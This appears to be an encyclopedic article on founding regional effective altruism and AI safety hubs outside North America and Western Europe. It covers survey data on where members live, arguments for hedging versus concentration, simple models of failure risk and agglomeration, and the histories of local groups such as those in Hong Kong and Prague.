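# Building regional hubs for effective altruism and AI safety outside North America and Western Europe

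## What a regional hub is and where the two fields are concentrated

In effective altruism and AI safety, a regional hub is a place outside North America and Western Europe with enough people, regular activity and paid work that newcomers can join the field there and stay in it. Most of the people and money in both fields are in North America and Western Europe (the core regions). Three places there, the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford, have had an outsized influence since the beginning. Some members want to start hubs elsewhere in case any one centre fails, while others think concentration makes the work productive.

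Effective altruism is a philanthropic and intellectual movement that took shape around 2010. Its members use evidence and argument to try to find out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good, and then act on the answer. Its causes include global health, the welfare of farmed animals and risks to human survival. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied the movement as a form of philanthropy, comparing its work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They argued that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how members justify their work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the main conferences and supports local groups.

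AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s. The field first focused on alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match those of people, and has since expanded to include technical questions of governance and the safety of whole systems in use.

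The two fields share people, money and some of their history. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and AI safety drew several communities together, and how those ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Much of this happened outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as the researchers' own intellectual ecosystem. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, scholars have charged that the ties to effective altruism made AI safety ideologically uniform and shut out people outside the in-group.

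Effective altruism and AI safety now overlap partially at most. Of roughly 2,300 AI safety papers from the three largest machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, about 600 have a verifiable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. For 2026 alone, the figure is 150 out of 954. Many people who publish on AI safety may therefore have no connection with effective altruism, and a hub can serve one field without the other.

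### Groups, organisations, offices and hubs

People in both fields use "hub" loosely, and the word covers things that differ a good deal in cost and permanence.

A local group is a city, university or national community that meets and runs activities, usually with volunteers in charge. One example is the AI safety reading group at National Taiwan University in Taipei, where students and alumni meet every two weeks and sometimes hold intensive technical workshops.

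A national organisation is a formal body, normally a registered nonprofit with a board and a paid staff, often of only one or two people. It translates material, answers journalists, advises newcomers on careers and supports the smaller groups in its country. Some also act as the legal employer for people paid by projects abroad. EA Israel is a national organisation, and it has begun researching how people in Israel can use the resources they have to contribute most to particular causes.

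A shared office lets self-employed people and employees of different organisations work in the same place. Belgrade AI Safety offers low-cost desks in Serbia to individuals and organisations in the field.

A hub needs more than any of these on its own. The Singapore AI Safety Hub has an office and runs talks and hackathons, but the other institutions nearby are the stronger reason to count Singapore as a hub. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three people from the AI Safety Hub as contributors, alongside others from the National University of Singapore, the state programme AI Singapore and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A newcomer therefore has several possible employers in the city. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub mainly helps students enter the field through discussion groups, reading clubs and courses, so it is closer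 to a local group despite its name. Such a group may grow into a hub. One organisation can also fill several roles, as AI Safety South Africa does by running courses and events for the country and a co-working space in Cape Town.

These bodies mostly do field-building, which means bringing people into a field and preparing them for it rather than doing its research or policy work. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building for AI safety as the interventions aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" the intellectual community.

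### How Oxford, London and the Bay Area became centres

People already in Oxford founded the organisations there. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote on threats to human survival, set up Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Two other Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in 2009, asking members to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and CEA grew out of the same circle soon afterwards. The AI company DeepMind started in 2010 in London, about an hour away by train, and its founders kept it there after Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 the British government added a public employer, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

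The Bay Area has a different history, because two of its older organisations began elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute started in Atlanta in 2000, under another name, and moved to California in 2005. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was already in the area, and its partnership with GiveWell became Open Philanthropy, the main funder of both fields. Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 of the conference papers mentioned above, and the next most common philanthropic funder in ten. Two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), later started in San Francisco.

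Where founders happened to live explains Oxford and London fairly well. It explains less about the Bay Area, which drew organisations from other cities, and where being near donors and technology companies probably mattered more. The dates alone cannot show how much each cause contributed. Once a centre existed, later arrivals had good reason to follow earlier ones, because junior researchers need mentors and many of the few experienced researchers already lived there.

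Gebru (2022), writing as an outsider in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, described effective altruism as "based largely out of Oxford University and Silicon valley". This is a fair description of where the movement's institutions are, but not of where its members live.

### Where members of effective altruism live

The main evidence on members comes from the EA Survey, an open questionnaire for anyone who identifies with effective altruism or takes some part in it. In the 2024 round, 34.4% of respondents lived in the USA, 13.5% in the UK, 32% in the rest of Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. The countries with the next largest shares after the USA and UK were Germany (7.0%), the Netherlands (5.8%), Canada (4.8%) and Australia (3.9%). South-East Asia, Africa and the Middle East had few respondents or none.

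These categories do not match the core regions. "Rest of the world" includes Canada, so only about 15% of respondents lived outside Europe, the USA and Canada, while the European figure includes an unstated number of people in Eastern Europe. Low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the sample, and around half of those respondents came from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports roughly 1,850 respondents for the survey's questions on causes, and 7% of that number is about 130 people.

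The pattern changes slowly. *EA Survey 2018 Series* reports 36.33% of respondents in the USA and 16.19% in the UK, so the two countries' combined share fell by less than five percentage points in six years. There seem to be no newer figures by country. A headline on the EA Forum (2026) reports that 25% more people engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025, but does not give their locations.

London had the largest share of respondents of any city in 2024, at 6.7%, followed by the Bay Area (5.7%), Washington DC (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Together the four accounted for just under a fifth of respondents, and a majority lived outside the major hubs.

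Commitment is less evenly spread than membership. By their own ratings, 41% of the survey's respondents in the UK were highly engaged, compared with 28% in the rest of Europe, 24% in the USA and 25% elsewhere. In Oxford, 72% put themselves in the top category, as did about half in Washington and London. Oxford accounts for part of the UK's lead, but the UK is still ahead of the USA without it.

People also move to some of these places. Among respondents living in the UK, 34.1% were originally from another country, compared with 12.4% in the USA. The share was about a third in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada. It was highest in Switzerland, at 62%, mostly Germans, followed by French, while almost all respondents living in Poland were originally from there. The survey recorded only where people came from and where they live now, so it cannot show whether they moved because of effective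 altruism.

However, only 21.9% of American respondents and 25.8% of British ones belonged to a local group, compared with between 40% and 80% in many other countries. One explanation is that people in older communities drift away from groups but stay in touch through work and friends. In a new community the group may be the only way to take part.

Survey figures for any one small country are weak evidence. Respondents choose to take part, and a keen organiser who reminds everyone in the group can raise both the country's number of respondents and its apparent rate of group membership. Estonia, with a population of little more than a million, supplied 1.9% of respondents in 2024, or about 35 out of 1,850. A handful more or fewer would change its rank. Several countries have gone from the top ten in respondents per head in one year to no respondents in another. A founder who wants to know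 whether a city has an audience would learn more from attendance lists than from the city's place in the survey.

### Where AI safety work happens

Nobody appears to have published a census of AI safety workers by country. The nearest thing is a list of organisations from September 2025, compiled by searching the web and estimating from each organisation's website how many of its staff work on safety. The total was about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same method gave 400 in 2022.

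The total is probably too low, because it leaves out academics and company researchers who work on safety without using the label, and has limited coverage of Chinese institutes. Some entries inflate it, since one training organisation appears twice and a Cambridge centre counts for 25 people although perhaps a quarter of its work concerns risks from advanced AI. The number will also have risen since, because research fellowships expected to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, though not all of them will have found jobs in the field.

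The list does not record location. Judging by the organisations themselves, at least seven entries are based outside the core regions, five in China with about 45 people and two in Prague with ten. Together they account for one in twenty of the workers listed. The real share is likely to be higher, for the reasons just given, but unless the list omits a great many people elsewhere, most of the field's specialists work in a few rich countries.

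Research output is much less concentrated. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles and sorts them by the country of the authors' institutions. The table combines figures for 2019 to 2024 from ETO's *AI safety*.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of the most-cited tenth |
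|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 4% |

India publishes nearly as many articles as the UK, but other researchers cite them far less often. Singapore is not among the ten countries that publish the most, but it ranks seventh by number of articles among the most-cited 10%, with 165.

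ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* notes that ETO uses a broad definition that includes security and related concerns, that its model makes mistakes, and that its data exclude articles published only in Chinese. In that earlier edition, which covers 2018 to 2023, American authors account for 30% of all articles, compared with 21% in the newer one. Replacing one year of data with another could hardly cause such a drop, so ETO may have changed its method or the set of articles it counts, and the two editions cannot safely be compared.

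Stricter counts of safety papers exist, but they are not broken down by country. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers accepted at leading machine-learning and AI ethics venues rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Hub planners can best use the ETO figures as a guide to where trained researchers already work on related problems, though the figures do not show how many of those researchers would come to a meeting.

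Local communities are easier to locate. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory on the website AISafety.com, has no regional totals, but counting the entries tied to a place gives about 136:

| Region | Communities |
|---|---|
| North America | 50 |
| Western Europe | 41 |
| Asia | 14 |
| Oceania | 11 |
| Latin America | 9 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Middle East | 2 |

A third of the communities are outside the core regions, a far larger share than of the listed jobs. The count is approximate because it includes a few inactive groups and misses some that organise only through social media, such as AI Safety Poland. It also gives a student group in Nsukka, Nigeria, the same weight as the London Initiative for Safe AI, whose office houses research organisations.

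## Deciding whether to spread out or concentrate

Building a hub outside the core regions takes money and the time of capable organisers, and it can draw people away from centres where they would have worked well. A funder could often spend the same money enlarging an existing centre. Whether a new hub is better depends mainly on which risks it would avoid and how many of its people could have moved to an existing centre instead.

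Members of the effective altruism community debated a version of this question in 2022, when one of them proposed online that the American community should centre on the East Coast rather than the Bay Area. The cities between Boston and Washington had more leading universities, were closer to federal policymakers and biosecurity researchers, and cost less to travel between. That member also thought that ties to more cities would protect the movement's reputation at a time when critics were portraying it as the pet project of Silicon Valley billionaires.

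A reader in Israel wanted to go further and hedge by having more hubs in more countries, particularly outside North America and Western Europe. They doubted that AI work had to be in California, since DeepMind was mostly in London, and Google and Meta had AI researchers in many places. Of the twenty universities then ranked highest for AI research, only Stanford was in the Bay Area, while seven were in China and one was in Israel. The reader conceded that universities did little AI safety research anywhere.

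Several people replied that a new organisation outside the Bay Area would be far from funders and most other organisations. People went to Berkeley because they expected others to go there, so leaving made sense only if many left together. One participant said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had considered moving to Bellingham, Washington, to save money, but dropped the plan because the existing community was too important. Others saw no need to choose one place and wanted people to start projects wherever they already lived.

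### Reasons to spread out

Hedging means spreading people and institutions over several places so that one failure does not damage all of them. A field based mostly in one country is exposed to that country's politics. A hostile government could frighten off donors, keep researchers out of public bodies or stop issuing visas to foreign staff, which would affect every city in the country at once. Other dangers are local. A severe earthquake in the Bay Area, which lies on several active faults, could close offices there for months. Institutions also end for more ordinary reasons, as when Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Many of its researchers carried on because they had other places to work.

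There seem to be no published estimates of how likely any of these events is to end work in a whole city. The case for hedging therefore depends on judgements about rare events, and people who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about it.

Spreading out protects less against reputational damage than against political trouble or earthquakes. A hub abroad can earn its own standing with local universities and officials, and that standing may survive bad press about Silicon Valley. But if the hub uses the name of effective altruism, a scandal in California or London will affect it within a day.

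Some people cannot move to an existing centre, which is a reason to spread out even if no centre ever fails. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that many AI safety jobs require or strongly favour relocation. A student can move to Berkeley fairly easily, but someone in mid-career with a family and a house often cannot, however convinced they are that the work matters. The same is true of people who could found an organisation. The essay recommends co-working spaces for new organisations, independent researchers, student groups and staff of organisations based elsewhere. Remote workers might also get more done there than at home.

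The essay's examples of cities without a hub, including Seattle, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal, are all North American. Its reasoning applies more strongly to Lagos or Manila, where someone who wants to work in Berkeley needs a visa as well as a willingness to move. It also applies to China and India, which have many researchers working on related problems but very few specialist jobs in the field.

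A further concern is groupthink. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that too much concentration discourages new ideas, and says that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities and improve each other's work by arguing. This is an unmeasured impression, and distance alone would not make people think independently. Members of a new hub who took the same online courses as everyone else and apply to the same funder may well hold the same opinions as people in Berkeley. A hub adds more variety if its members bring experience that the centres lack, for example of their own country's civil service or industry.

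Governments outside the core regions also make decisions about AI, and officials tend to take advice from people they already know. A specialist who speaks the language and lives in the country for years can build those relationships, which a visitor from London usually cannot. This is a reason to build hubs in particular capitals, but not in every large city.

### Reasons to concentrate

Most of the benefits of a centre come from access to other people. Researchers at an AI company know what its newest systems can do before anyone outside does, and a safety researcher who meets them regularly learns which problems are current. People are also more likely to persuade a company to adopt a safety test if they can explain it in person. In its planning for the year, Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, listed its distance from many of the major AI companies as a drawback and noted that METR,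 which tests advanced AI models, was thinking of moving to offices very close to them. If organisations in San Francisco care about being within walking distance of these companies, a researcher in Nairobi is at a real disadvantage for work that depends on them.

Funders are more willing to support people they have met or whose referees they trust. Experienced mentors are scarce, and if everyone is in the same place, each can supervise more juniors and hand them on to colleagues more easily. An employee whose project ends can find another job without moving, which makes joining a small organisation less risky.

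An established meeting point is hard to move, even when everyone can name a better one. Each organisation gains by being near the others, so the first to leave loses the most. One participant in the 2022 debate thought that a coordinated move could take whole organisations weeks or months of work. A regional hub avoids part of this problem if it recruits people who were not already in the centre, but it still has to persuade them that others will come. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a community struggles to grow without an office and few funders want to rent an office for a community that does not exist.

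The same essay lists organisers' time as an objection. Setting up a hub well is hard, and the people who can do it could do other valuable work. An excellent organiser who spends three years on leases, payroll and grant applications in a new city might otherwise have run a research programme in London. The essay treats money as a lesser obstacle, on the grounds that AI safety is not generally short of it, though local groups in poorer countries may disagree.

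Advocates of concentrating and of spreading out often have different kinds of work in mind. People who develop new ideas together gain a lot from being in the same room, and those who make the strongest claims for the Bay Area think influence over the leading AI companies matters most. A hub that tries to copy Berkeley competes with it on the work where Berkeley is strongest. Teaching newcomers, translating material and advising a government all have to be done locally, and the people who do them may need only occasional contact with California.

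### How much protection additional hubs give

A small model makes the hedging argument more exact. All its probabilities are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. Take a fixed period, say ten years, and let c be the probability of a common shock, meaning an event that brings down every hub at once. If there is no common shock, each hub fails separately with probability q. The probability that all n hubs fail is then

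c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Suppose a common shock that makes every hub fail has probability c = 0.05, and each hub otherwise fails independently with probability q = 0.2. A single hub then fails with probability 24%. Two hubs both fail with probability 8.8%, and three all fail with probability 5.8%. A fourth hub lowers the probability only to 5.2%. It can never fall below 5%, because extra hubs give no protection against the common shock.

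Sharing a funder raises c, the chance that a single shock closes every hub. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, groups in many countries were affected within days, because its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. If dependence on one funder raised c to 0.15, the chance of three hubs all failing would be 15.7%, which is higher than the chance of two hubs both failing with c at 0.05. Both fields already depend heavily on Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, so finding a second source of money may protect a field better than opening another office.

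The model also has to account for existing hubs. If the Bay Area, London and Oxford counted as three independent hubs, a fourth would lower the risk of every hub failing by less than one percentage point, wherever it was. The case for regional hubs is stronger if the existing centres share risks that don't affect other places. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a shock that ends work throughout the core regions and nowhere else. The chance that all three core hubs fail is then 15.2%. A fourth hub in the core regions lowers this to 14.6%, but one outside them lowers it to 7.0%. Even an unreliable outside hub, with a 50% chance of failing by itself, would lower it to 10.1%.

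Ten per cent is probably too high for an event that severe, but even with a lower figure, a hub outside the core regions would protect more than an equally reliable one inside them. This holds only if the outside hub is independent. If it depends on grants from the core regions and would close when those grants stopped, it gives no more protection than a fourth core hub.

Spreading out does not raise the expected number of people who keep working. In the basic version of the model, each hub survives with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so a field of 1,000 people keeps 760 on average, whether they work in one place or ten. If the field's value is proportional to the number of people who remain, spreading out makes the result more predictable but does not increase its expected value.

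Hedging can add value if the field must stay above a minimum size to recover. A field that loses too many experienced people may be unable to train new ones or may lose the confidence of donors and officials, and then the remaining members gradually leave too. The table gives the probability that a field of 1,000 people falls below the minimum, with c = 0.05 and q = 0.2 as before.

| People needed to recover | One hub of 1,000 | Two hubs of 500 | Three hubs of 333 | One hub of 900 and one of 100 |
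|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 400 | 24% | 8.8% | 14.9% | 24% |
| 600 | 24% | 39.2% | 14.9% | 24% |

Spreading out can increase the risk. If recovery takes 600 people, two hubs of 500 must both survive, and the risk rises from 24% to 39.2%. The last column is closest to what regional hubs could achieve in the near future. A hub of 100 people protects the field only if that many are enough to rebuild it.

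Small regional hubs might be enough to restart the field after a disaster. The number of AI safety workers nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so the field can grow quickly from a small base. However, it grew while donors were generous and public interest was rising, and neither might be true after a disaster. The type of people in a hub matters as well as the number. Thirty experienced researchers would restart technical research more easily than a hundred organisers and students.

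### What concentration is worth

Agglomeration is the gain in productivity that people get from working near many others in the same field. In a common model, each person's output grows in proportion to N^b, where N is the number of people in the place, so their total output grows in proportion to N^(1+b). With b = 0.07, doubling the number of people makes each person about 5% more productive.

Suppose a tenth of the people in a single centre move to a new hub. Total output falls by roughly 2%, to 0.9^1.07 + 0.1^1.07, or about 0.979 of what it was. The people who move each become about 15% less productive, which accounts for most of the loss. Those who stay each become less than 1% less productive. Splitting the centre into equal halves would reduce total output by nearly 5%.

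The result is different if the new hub's members could never have moved to the centre, because the centre then loses nobody and whatever the hub produces is extra. In practice, a hub will contain some people who could have moved and some who could not. With b = 0.07, a hub a tenth of the centre's size raises total output as long as slightly more than a fifth of its members could not have worked in the centre. This calculation leaves out the hub's running costs and assumes that its members are as capable as those in the centre, so a prudent founder would want a larger share.

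Hedging against collapse may justify the 2% loss of output. In the most favourable row of the table, moving 100 people to a second hub cuts the probability of an unrecoverable collapse by about 15 percentage points. The move is then worthwhile if avoiding that collapse is worth more than roughly a seventh of the field's output over the whole period. Someone who expects the field to matter for decades would readily agree that it is. If the field needs 400 people to recover, however, the same move gives no protection and still reduces output by 2%.

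These figures depend on b, and the best-known estimate of b comes from American patents. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2019) used patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors, the most prolific 10%. He defined a cluster as the inventors in one city and one research field in a given year, and measured how each inventor's patent output changed with the size of their cluster. He adjusted for lasting differences between inventors and between firms, and for conditions in each city and year. The elasticity was 0.0662, so inventors produced about 0.66% more patents when their cluster was 10% larger. This corresponds to the b of 0.07 used above.

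Moretti also looked at Rochester, in New York State, where the film manufacturer Kodak employed about half of all inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed Kodak's main business, and the city's cluster shrank by 49.2% relative to other cities. Moretti found that even inventors who had worked neither for Kodak nor on photography became about 20% less productive compared with inventors elsewhere. He also calculated that if inventors in each field were spread evenly over American cities, the country would produce about 11% fewer patents. Inventors in small cities would become more productive, but those in places such as Silicon Valley would lose more.

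There is now serious doubt about whether larger clusters cause the higher output. The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's study in 2021, has accepted a critical comment by Wiebe (2026), *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. Productive inventors may choose to live in large clusters, which would produce the same pattern even if the clusters did nothing for them. Moretti checked for this by following inventors before and after they moved. Wiebe shows that the check did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving, and he finds no effect once it does. He adds that errors in the data about who moved could hide a real effect.

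Moretti's other safeguard was to predict the size of local clusters from the growth of firms' laboratories in other cities, to remove the influence of factors such as local subsidies. Because of a programming error, the calculation subtracted one city's figures from another's instead of subtracting figures for the same city in different years. With the error corrected, the result is no longer statistically significant. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe explains that Coefficient Giving hired him for what began as a small extension of the study, because it was the main evidence on technology clusters that the funder's housing policy grants relied on. None of the ten problems he lists is specific to the Rochester comparison. But Rochester is one city, and the loss of its largest employer may have hurt other inventors in ways that have little to do with the exchange of ideas.

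Some of Wiebe's corrections would strengthen the case for concentration if the effect were real. In the comment's appendix, Wiebe divides clusters into four groups by size. The elasticity rises from about 0.02 in the smallest clusters to 0.14 in the largest when he forms the groups within each field and year, and from roughly zero to 0.22 when he forms them across all fields and years. On this pattern, a new hub that grew from ten people to twenty would hardly become more productive per person, while a researcher who left the largest centre would lose a lot of productivity. Moving a tenth of a centre would reduce total output by about 4% with an elasticity of 0.14 and 6% with an elasticity of 0.22.

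Other corrections favour spreading out. Moretti found that patents from larger clusters received more citations, but Wiebe finds that they receive fewer, perhaps because firms there file more low-quality patents for use in lawsuits. The elasticity is slightly negative for the less prolific nine-tenths of inventors, so they produce fewer patents in larger clusters. This suggests that junior researchers may not automatically benefit from a large centre, although a junior inventor in a company is in a rather different position from a research fellow with a mentor.

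Newer work gives better reason to think that people learn from those around them. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) studied how the top 5% of American inventors affected the places they moved to between 1977 and 2009. State income taxes influenced where these inventors went, so the study used tax differences to predict arrivals. This separates the effect of an arrival from the attraction of a place that was already thriving, as long as taxes in distant states do not affect local patenting in some other way. One additional top inventor raised the patent output of local inventors by 6%, and by 4% among those who neither worked for the same organisation as the newcomer nor shared a patent with them.

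This estimate cannot replace b in the calculation above, because it measures the effect of one exceptional person, not a larger cluster. The result is still somewhat encouraging for regional hubs because it is not confined to places like Silicon Valley; the average American locality in the study received fewer than one top inventor every two years. A small hub may gain more from attracting one senior researcher than from adding several beginners.

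For AI safety, b plausibly lies between zero and 0.2, with 0.07 a reasonable but rough middle value. All these studies count patents in American industry, and their data end before 2010. Inventors who move between American cities keep the same language, laws and access to capital, whereas a researcher in Accra or Tbilisi may lack much of what colleagues in London have. The disadvantage of working far from the centre could therefore be greater than the patent studies suggest. But AI safety researchers publish much of their work openly, which could make the disadvantage smaller.

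### Working together at a distance

Members of a regional hub can work with people in the centres by video call, which ought to recover some of what they lose by living elsewhere. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) examined how well remote work like this goes, using 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. They called a team remote if its members were in two or more cities. They gave each paper or patent a disruption score based on later citations. The score is high if later authors cite the work without citing the earlier work it built on, a sign that it has replaced its predecessors. It is low if they cite both.

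Of papers by teams in one city, 28% had a positive score, compared with 22% of those by authors more than 600 kilometres apart. But remote teams differ from local ones in other ways, and after adjusting for field, period, team size and the authors themselves, Lin and colleagues found a much smaller difference, 20.4% against 19.5%. For patents, the adjusted figures were 58.2% and 56.5%. Remote work was therefore somewhat less likely to change the direction of a field, but it was not less influential overall, since papers by widely separated authors received more citations on average.

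The division of work within teams changed more. Lin and colleagues collected nearly 90,000 statements in which authors reported who did what on a paper. When the same scientist went from a local team to a remote one, the probability that they helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the probability that they performed experiments stayed almost the same. A gap in seniority also mattered more in remote teams, where two authors with equal citations conceived the research together in 33% of cases, compared with 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In local teams, the citation gap made almost no difference.

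A student in Cape Town with a supervisor in Berkeley is more likely than one with a local supervisor to end up running experiments that someone else designed. That can be a good start, but it does little to train researchers who can lead projects at home. Hubs that rely on remote mentors would probably gain more from extended visits early in a project, when people are still choosing the question, than from the same amount of time near the end.

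The study has limits as evidence against regional hubs. The papers go back to 1960, long before video calls, and the statements about authors' roles come from only four journals. Nobody assigned teams to be local or remote, so unmeasured differences may explain some of the results. Lin and colleagues also compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, and a regional hub can have local teams of its own. A hub would give someone who now works alone at home in Manila, with colleagues in London, a chance to work face to face. The findings count against a hub whose members work only on projects run from abroad, but they support one with at least one research group of its own.

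### Whether a new hub would be ready in time

One objection to founding new hubs is that, if AI timelines are short, they may mature too late. If AI systems soon do most AI research themselves, or if governments and companies make the most important decisions within a few years, a hub that needs five years to train its first senior researchers will miss the period when they would have been most useful. A funder who expects this would instead fund organisations that already work well.

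Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will match people across most intellectual work range from before 2030 to around the middle of the century, partly because some forecasters have a much more demanding standard in mind than others. A founder therefore cannot settle the question by picking one date, but can ask how the hub would do under several.

Suppose that a hub founded at the end of 2026 needs four years before it does much useful work, and that it stops being useful when AI reaches this level. The same money could instead enlarge an existing centre, where the new staff would be useful at once.

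| AI reaches this level at the end of | Useful years from a new hub | Useful years from enlarging a centre | How much more productive per year the hub must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 2 | It cannot catch up |
| 2032 | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| 2050 | 20 | 24 | 1.2 times |

A founder who gives the three dates probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% should expect 4.8 useful years from the hub and 8 from the centre. To match the centre, the hub would have to be about 1.7 times as productive per year for the same money. Lower salaries and rents might make that possible in some countries, as might hiring people the centre could never have employed. More than four-fifths of the hub's expected useful years come from the 2050 case, even though it has only a 20% chance. Anyone who thinks a late date is very unlikely should therefore not found a hub that takes four years to become useful.

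Shortening the time a hub takes to mature helps most in the middle case. If the hub took two years instead of four, it would have four useful years before 2032 rather than two. This favours places that already have trained researchers and a functioning local group over places where an organiser would have to begin with introductory courses. The table leaves out anything of value a hub may produce before it matures, such as preparing people who then take jobs elsewhere.

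Short timelines also weaken the argument for hedging. If a hub has a 20% chance of failing over ten years, and the risk is the same every year, it has only about a 4% chance of failing within two years. A new hub would also still be too small to take over. But if a field did collapse shortly before AI became very capable, it would have no time to rebuild, so people already working in a second place would be more valuable than usual. This strengthens the case for existing hubs, such as Singapore's, far more than the case for founding new ones.

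## How local communities have formed, lasted and failed

Earlier attempts suggest roughly how long a community takes to become useful. Prague, one of the best-documented communities outside the core regions, had about five members in 2016 and about twenty people working full time in 2022. Most other attempts are less well documented, especially those that failed. The broadest of these began in 2015, when a volunteer looked for effective altruism contacts in dozens of cities at once.

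### Seeding groups in 52 places

In January 2015 Tom Ash asked people he knew around the world to act as the contact for their city, the least demanding kind of local presence he could think of. Anyone curious could meet them for coffee or write to them, and Ash hoped that some contacts would find enough people to start regular meetings. He had been sceptical about local outreach until another member persuaded him that it might be highly valuable. *Creating a local effective altruist presence* describes the project as a quick way to find out whether it was.

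By March Ash had contacts in 52 new places, mostly cities but also a few regions and whole countries. Nearly half were in the United States. Twelve were outside the core regions: Adelaide, Perth, Christchurch, Hong Kong, Singapore, Prague, Brno, Bulgaria, Russia, India, Israel and Mexico. None was in Africa. In many places he knew of only a few interested people, so a "presence" could be one person who had agreed to answer emails.

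The project became the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), which gave groups free websites and other practical help. In November 2015, LEAN's *Publicly introducing the Local Effective Altruism Network* reported 80 seeded groups, "some already quite active". The total later passed 100.

There seems to be no published list of which groups survived, but a 2017 LEAN survey gives a rough idea. It reached 98 groups, of which 58% were less than two years old, so only about 40 dated from 2015 or earlier. At least ten of the original 52 had closed, restarted later or not answered the survey. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because some of those 40 groups had nothing to do with Ash's project.

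The groups that answered were mostly small, with a median of ten members, and 30 of 89 organisers thought their group was unlikely to continue after they left. Older groups were larger: 68% of those in their first year had fewer than ten members, compared with 14% of those three to four years old. LEAN suggested that many young groups might still grow, but the same pattern would appear if small groups usually closed within three years.

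In a public exchange about strategy, a LEAN staff member said that most seeded groups would die out without continued encouragement and guidance. A critic replied that success depended mainly on the founder, whose abilities outsiders could do little to improve, and that trying to save failing groups was probably a waste of effort. Neither gave figures on how many groups had closed.

LEAN announced in *Local Effective Altruism Network's New Focus for 2019* that it would stop supporting groups directly. CEA had begun paying organisers through its Community Building Grants and had expanded its groups team from one person to three. LEAN closed in 2020, according to the EA Forum.

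A second survey, LEAN and Rethink Priorities' *Local EA Group Organizers Survey 2019*, reached 176 groups, of which about fourteen (8%) were in Asia, five (3%) in Latin America and five (3%) in Africa. Organisers who expected their group to end most often blamed a lack of motivated or suitable successors. City groups were less confident of surviving than university groups, even though students graduate, but nobody checked these guesses against what happened later. The survey also counted only groups that still existed. Nash wrote in *Neglected EA regions* (February 2020) that people outside Europe and the USA sometimes found no group for their country, or an abandoned one.

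Of the twelve places outside the core regions, at least Prague, Hong Kong, Singapore and Israel have since had an organised community. Ash's contacts may have had little to do with some of these. The founders of the Prague association came from an existing group, and their history of the association does not mention him. Ash listed Buenos Aires as a city that already had a presence, but its present AI safety group started only in 2024.

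Hong Kong's group fits the original hope better. *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Cuevas, 2023) dates the group to 2015 and reports that 107 people had gone through its introductory course since 2020. Its fortnightly socials drew eight to twenty people. The group had lasted eight years and received its first grants for part-time organisers, but it was still a local group by the standard used here.

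### Four communities compared

| | Hong Kong | Prague | Cape Town | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2015 | 2016 | By 2023 | 2024 |
| Founders | A group based at the University of Hong Kong | Members of a local rationality group | Leo Hyams and others | Local volunteers |
| Early activity | Local meetings | A conference for over 100 people | Reading groups and a workshop | Introductory courses |
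| First paid work | Two part-time organisers, 2023 | Part-paid staff, 2018 | A four-month grant, 2023 | Part-time staff, paid by the directors |
| Institutional host | Its own company, from 2023 | Its own association | Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor | None reported |
| Leaders who left | None reported | Two chairmen by October 2017 | None reported | None reported |
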